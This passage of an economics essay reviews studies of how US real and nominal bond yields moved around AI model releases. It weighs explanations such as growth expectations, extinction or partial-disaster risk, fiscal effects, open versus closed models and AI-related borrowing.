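Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to judge whether each release was good or bad news about the speed of AI progress. Forecasters there predict when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. If the median forecast moved earlier in the 15 trading days on either side of a release, they counted the release as good news. The forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

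Yields fell clearly around the 17 dates but not around the 13. The two groups may still not differ, since 13 dates may be too few to reveal a fall. A rank correlation tests more directly whether yields fell most around the releases that brought the forecast forward most. For the ten-year TIPS yield, this correlation is 0.61 over the 15-day window, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, but only 0.22 over the 30-day window, which could easily be.

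If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise around the 13 releases that lengthened timelines. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these 13 releases and by 1.3 points around the 17 that shortened timelines. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from releases in 2022 and 2023. By autumn 2023 the forecast was already above 95% and had little room to rise.

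Real yields fell most at short maturities around the 17 releases, which is also hard to explain by expectations of transformative AI. Expecting general AI in the 2030s shouldn't move a two-year yield much. Investors would have to expect large effects within two years, or be responding to something more ordinary, such as the likely path of the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

### What changed from the 2025 version

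The July 2025 version covered only 2023 and 2024, partly to avoid the tariff announcements of 2025, and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. In that version, Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points, using simple averages over windows of up to 15 days before and after. They had no Metaculus split and did not test for extinction beliefs.

The new version also changes some dates. It dates OpenAI's o1 to the preview in September 2024 instead of the full release that December, and moves xAI's Grok 1.5 from 28 March to 15 May 2024. Yields still fall with the revised list of events, which makes the result somewhat more credible, though the two samples share many dates.

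In the first version of the paper, the average size of yield changes around releases, whether up or down, was no larger than around random dates. Only the direction was unusual. Andrews and Farboodi wrote that they had expected the reverse, because a release that taught investors a lot about AI should move yields more than usual, sometimes up and sometimes down. Small, consistent falls look more like a series of mild surprises than like investors repeatedly changing their minds about humanity's future.

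Their interpretation has become more cautious too. In 2025 they read the result as lower expected growth, less fear of existential risk, or both. In the 2026 version they treat this as one of several possible readings, and they think their data can't settle which is right.

### A test for extinction beliefs

A fall in yields could mean investors had become less afraid of extinction. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi apply their result on price ratios to an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS that pay on the same date. If only the chance of extinction or "bliss" changed, the ratio of the two bonds' prices would stay the same.

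Suppose investors lower their estimate of the chance of extinction within 20 years from 10% to 9%, and change no other belief. The chance that a payment will be worth something to someone rises from 90% to 91%. Both 20-year bonds become 1.1% more expensive, and the ratio of their prices stays the same. In symbols, with nominal yield y, TIPS yield r and h years to maturity, the ratio is

price of Treasury ÷ price of TIPS = ((1 + y) ÷ (1 + r))^(−h).

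Around AI releases, the ratio barely moved at short maturities but rose at long ones. The rise is marginally significant at a maturity of nine years and more significant at longer maturities. So changing beliefs about extinction or bliss can't be the only reason both yields fell. Ordinary Treasury bonds gained more than TIPS, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation in the long run.

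The rise in the price ratio shows that something besides extinction risk changed, but extinction risk may have changed too. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction fell by 0.07 percentage points, which would lower both yields by seven basis points, and expected inflation separately fell by three basis points. The Treasury yield would fall by ten basis points and the TIPS yield by seven. The price ratio would rise, as it did, even though the whole fall in the real yield came from less fear of extinction.

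The test also pools all 30 releases, although the fall in real yields comes mainly from 17 of them. For those 17, the gap between Treasury and TIPS yields narrowed only at long maturities, and the change was marginally significant only at the longest. The gap didn't change significantly at short maturities, where real yields fell most, so the test gives no reason to reject extinction beliefs as the cause of that part of the fall. The ratio could also rise because investors became willing to pay more for bonds that are easier to sell than TIPS.

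### What the fall would mean in a simple model

To turn the fall into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi use a model with one representative person, like the one behind the Euler equation. They look at forward rates, the rates that today's yields imply for later periods, starting ten years from now. In simplified form, the average real rate for the n years after year ten is

ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²nσ² − x.

Here δ is the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or bliss), μ is the growth people expect AI to add, σ is their uncertainty about that growth, and x covers all other possible changes in consumption. The other symbols have their usual meanings.

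Around an average release, forward rates fell by 0.098 percentage points at every horizon, relative to other dates. Only 1.3% of random sets of dates gave so large a fall. With γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi can explain it in two ways, or by a mixture of them:

- Expected growth fell by 0.049 percentage points a year, because 0.098 ÷ 2 = 0.049.
- The yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 percentage points.

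Both become hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, about equal to the entire growth rate in the Ramsey rule's original example. The annual chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Since that chance can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start from at least 2.93% a year, or about 59% over 30 years, unless they became more worried again between releases.

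The growth reading also conflicts with AI companies' heavy investment. Andrews and Farboodi mention work by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, who infer from this investment that expected growth is high, though very uncertain.

### Which kind of uncertainty the model can detect

Andrews and Farboodi find that greater uncertainty, which could lower yields through precautionary saving, played very little role. This conclusion depends on how their model represents uncertainty.

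The model assumes that AI changes growth by a fixed amount every year, which people don't know. Errors in their estimates compound over time, so uncertainty matters more for distant payments. With γ = 2, raising σ from zero to one percentage point lowers the one-year average forward rate by 0.02 points and the ten-year average by 0.2 points. More uncertainty would therefore lower long forward rates more than short ones. Around AI releases, forward rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon, so in the model, greater uncertainty explains none of the fall.

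A constant chance of a partial disaster would not produce that slope. With a yearly hazard p and a permanent multiplier m, it lowers forward rates at every horizon by p(m − 1). This effect belongs in the formula's x term, which Andrews and Farboodi assume changes by the same average amount around AI releases as at other times. A release that makes people more afraid of a partial disaster breaks this assumption. Their estimates would then count the resulting fall in rates as lower expected growth or a lower chance of extinction.

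So their finding about uncertainty doesn't rule out the partial-disaster channel. This is an inference from the equations in their appendix, and they do not draw it themselves. The table shows how much the yearly hazard of a partial disaster would have to rise to produce the whole fall in forward rates:

| Survivors' loss | Risk aversion (γ) | Rise in hazard per release | Rise over 30 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
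| 30% | 2 | 0.094 points | 2.8 points |
| 30% | 4 | 0.031 points | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 2 | 0.033 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 4 | 0.007 points | 0.2 points |

With γ = 4 and a loss of half, investors need only have raised their estimate of the yearly chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points over three years of AI releases. That is much easier to believe than a 1.5-point fall in expected growth. An increase that small would be enough to explain the yields, but this isn't evidence that investors made it.

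The model's estimates cover only dangers that investors expect after the first decade, because the forward rate runs from year 10 to year 20. If investors expect a disaster before year 10 and think the loss would be permanent, payments in both years rise in value by the same proportion, so the forward rate does not change. The risk of extinction before year 10 cancels out in the same way.

### What extinction and partial disaster predict

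Real yields fell around the 17 releases that shortened timelines. This favours the partial-disaster channel, because a greater fear of extinction would have raised yields.

Extinction beliefs could still explain the fall in yields if the releases made extinction seem less likely. A new model might show that AI is advancing quickly but that its developers can control it. Or investors might have become more afraid of both extinction and a partial disaster, with the fear of a partial disaster having the larger effect on yields.

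Other prices provide little evidence for the partial-disaster channel. Companies are more likely to default in a disaster, so investors who fear one should demand a higher yield on corporate bonds relative to Treasury bonds. Andrews and Farboodi find that this spread narrowed slightly, if it changed at all, around the 17 releases, and widened around those that lengthened timelines. A flight to safety should also push shares down, but the S&P 500 share index and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently than around random dates. These comparisons are less persuasive because faster AI progress may also raise companies' expected profits, which would narrow spreads and support share prices.

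### Other reasons yields might fall

**Income shifts.** Andrews and Farboodi explain that the people who set the price of safe bonds in Maresca's model may expect to become poorer while the economy booms, much like the household in Chen's model. Maresca's model correctly predicts that yields fall, but according to the abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution, the effect is "muted for all maturities", even if firms adopt AI very quickly. The effect may be too weak to explain repeated falls of ten basis points at AI releases.

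**Saving by the rich.** Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, assumes that capital owners save more as they get wealthier. AI takes over tasks from workers, so more income goes to capital owners, whose extra saving lowers the interest rate. In the long run the rate is ρ ÷ (1 + θW), where W is capital owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 3% and θW doubles from 1 to 2, the rate falls from 1.5% to 1%. But the rate falls only after the economy has built a large stock of AI capital. During the boom, companies compete for funds and the rate rises. The model could explain a fall in distant forward rates, but not why real yields fell most at short maturities.

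Good news about AI could also make the US government more likely to repay its debts in full. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, even after higher real interest rates offset about half of the gain.

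If investors fully accounted for this, Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points, though this figure is rough because the article's notes give 101 for the same scenario. Kung and colleagues find that the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over fifteen days around 17 releases. On their figures, about 0.013 points of extra expected growth would explain that fall, so this is the only explanation in which a small, optimistic change in beliefs is enough.

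However, Andrews and Farboodi find that the price of insurance against a US government default hardly changed around the releases. That insurance doesn't cover inflation, so the explanation could still hold if investors had feared that the government would let inflation reduce its debts. This would also fit the rise in the price of Treasury bonds relative to TIPS. But it wouldn't explain the fall in TIPS yields, because TIPS protect their owners against inflation.

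The asset manager PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in long yields around AI releases came from a lower term premium, the extra yield investors demand for the risk of holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. That half doesn't come from lower expected short-term rates, so it is weak evidence that investors became more pessimistic about growth. It could come from safer public debt or stronger demand for safe assets.

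If companies expect AI to make new investment more profitable, they borrow more, which raises interest rates. Yields fell around AI model releases, so unless that was a coincidence, some other effect must have been stronger.

### Open and closed models

The fall in yields may not extend to AI releases in general. Most of the models in the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper were closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the company that made them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models with open weights, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its list has 47 releases up to August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed.

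Yields moved in opposite directions around the two kinds of release. The figures are changes from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it:

| 30-year bond | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −13 to −18 basis points | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| TIPS | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. The fall around closed models and the gap between the two groups are fairly robust, but the rise around open models is harder to distinguish from chance.

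Beliefs about catastrophe do not easily explain this result. Some people in the AI industry consider open models especially dangerous because users can remove their safeguards. If investors agreed and feared extinction, yields should have risen around open releases, as they did. If they feared cyberattacks and other survivable misuse, yields should have fallen. But closed models advance much the same technology, and yields fell around their releases. Fear of extinction explains that fall only if investors thought closed releases made the world safer.

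Björkegren mentions the more mundane possibility that open models lead to more borrowing, because they let many kinds of firms build their own AI systems, whereas the large technology companies can pay for much of their investment themselves. The two kinds of release may also have fallen at different moments in the bond market by chance, which is hard to rule out with about two dozen dates in each group.

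Metaculus forecasts didn't explain the differences between releases in this larger sample. Neither did a model's performance, its distance from the best models of the time or, among open models, whether it came from China. This is at odds with the split in Andrews and Farboodi's results. When they similarly expanded their own list with 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around releases that shortened timelines, but the result was less significant.

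The pooled result casts most doubt on the cumulative figures. Multiplying the average fall in yields by 30 makes sense only if the chosen releases represent AI progress as a whole. If open releases push yields back up, investors may have barely changed their beliefs about growth and catastrophe since 2022.

### The level of yields in 2026

Whatever happened to yields around the releases, they did not stay low. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the original argument about AI and real rates, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). By August, long-term real yields in the United States had reached their highest level in a decade.

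Analysts mostly attributed rising yields to causes other than extinction or explosive growth. In May the 30-year Treasury yield, which is nominal, rose to its highest level since 2007. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) cites analysts who blamed fears of inflation, changing expectations about the Federal Reserve and heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure. Technology companies had already raised $250 billion in debt markets that year. Fear of inflation raises nominal yields directly, but raises real yields mainly if investors expect the Federal Reserve to respond with higher rates.

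That response seems to have mattered most in the spring. The ten-year Treasury yield rose about 51 basis points between 27 February, just before a conflict broke out, and late May. PIMCO (2026) attributes 38 of these to higher expected short-term rates and 13 to a higher term premium.

AI borrowing raises yields because investors demand higher returns to hold more long-term bonds. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect the financing needs of AI data centers to be large and persistent. But the effect on Treasury yields is strongest when investors see the companies' bonds as close substitutes for government debt. In *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), published in early September when long yields were at multiyear highs, MSCI notes that many large technology companies have paid wider spreads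 since autumn 2025. Their bonds have become less like Treasury bonds, which should limit the effect.

AI can raise real yields even if no one expects it to cause extinction. Companies that borrow to build data centers add to the demand for savings now, whatever their lenders believe about AI's long-term effects.

The level of yields therefore can't distinguish the effect of extinction risk from that of partial-disaster risk. With γ = 2, a real yield one percentage point higher could mean that investors expect half a percentage point more growth a year, that they now see a 1% yearly chance of extinction, or that they no longer worry about a 1% yearly chance of losing 30% of their consumption. AI borrowing, government deficits or the Federal Reserve could also cause the rise without any change in beliefs about catastrophe.
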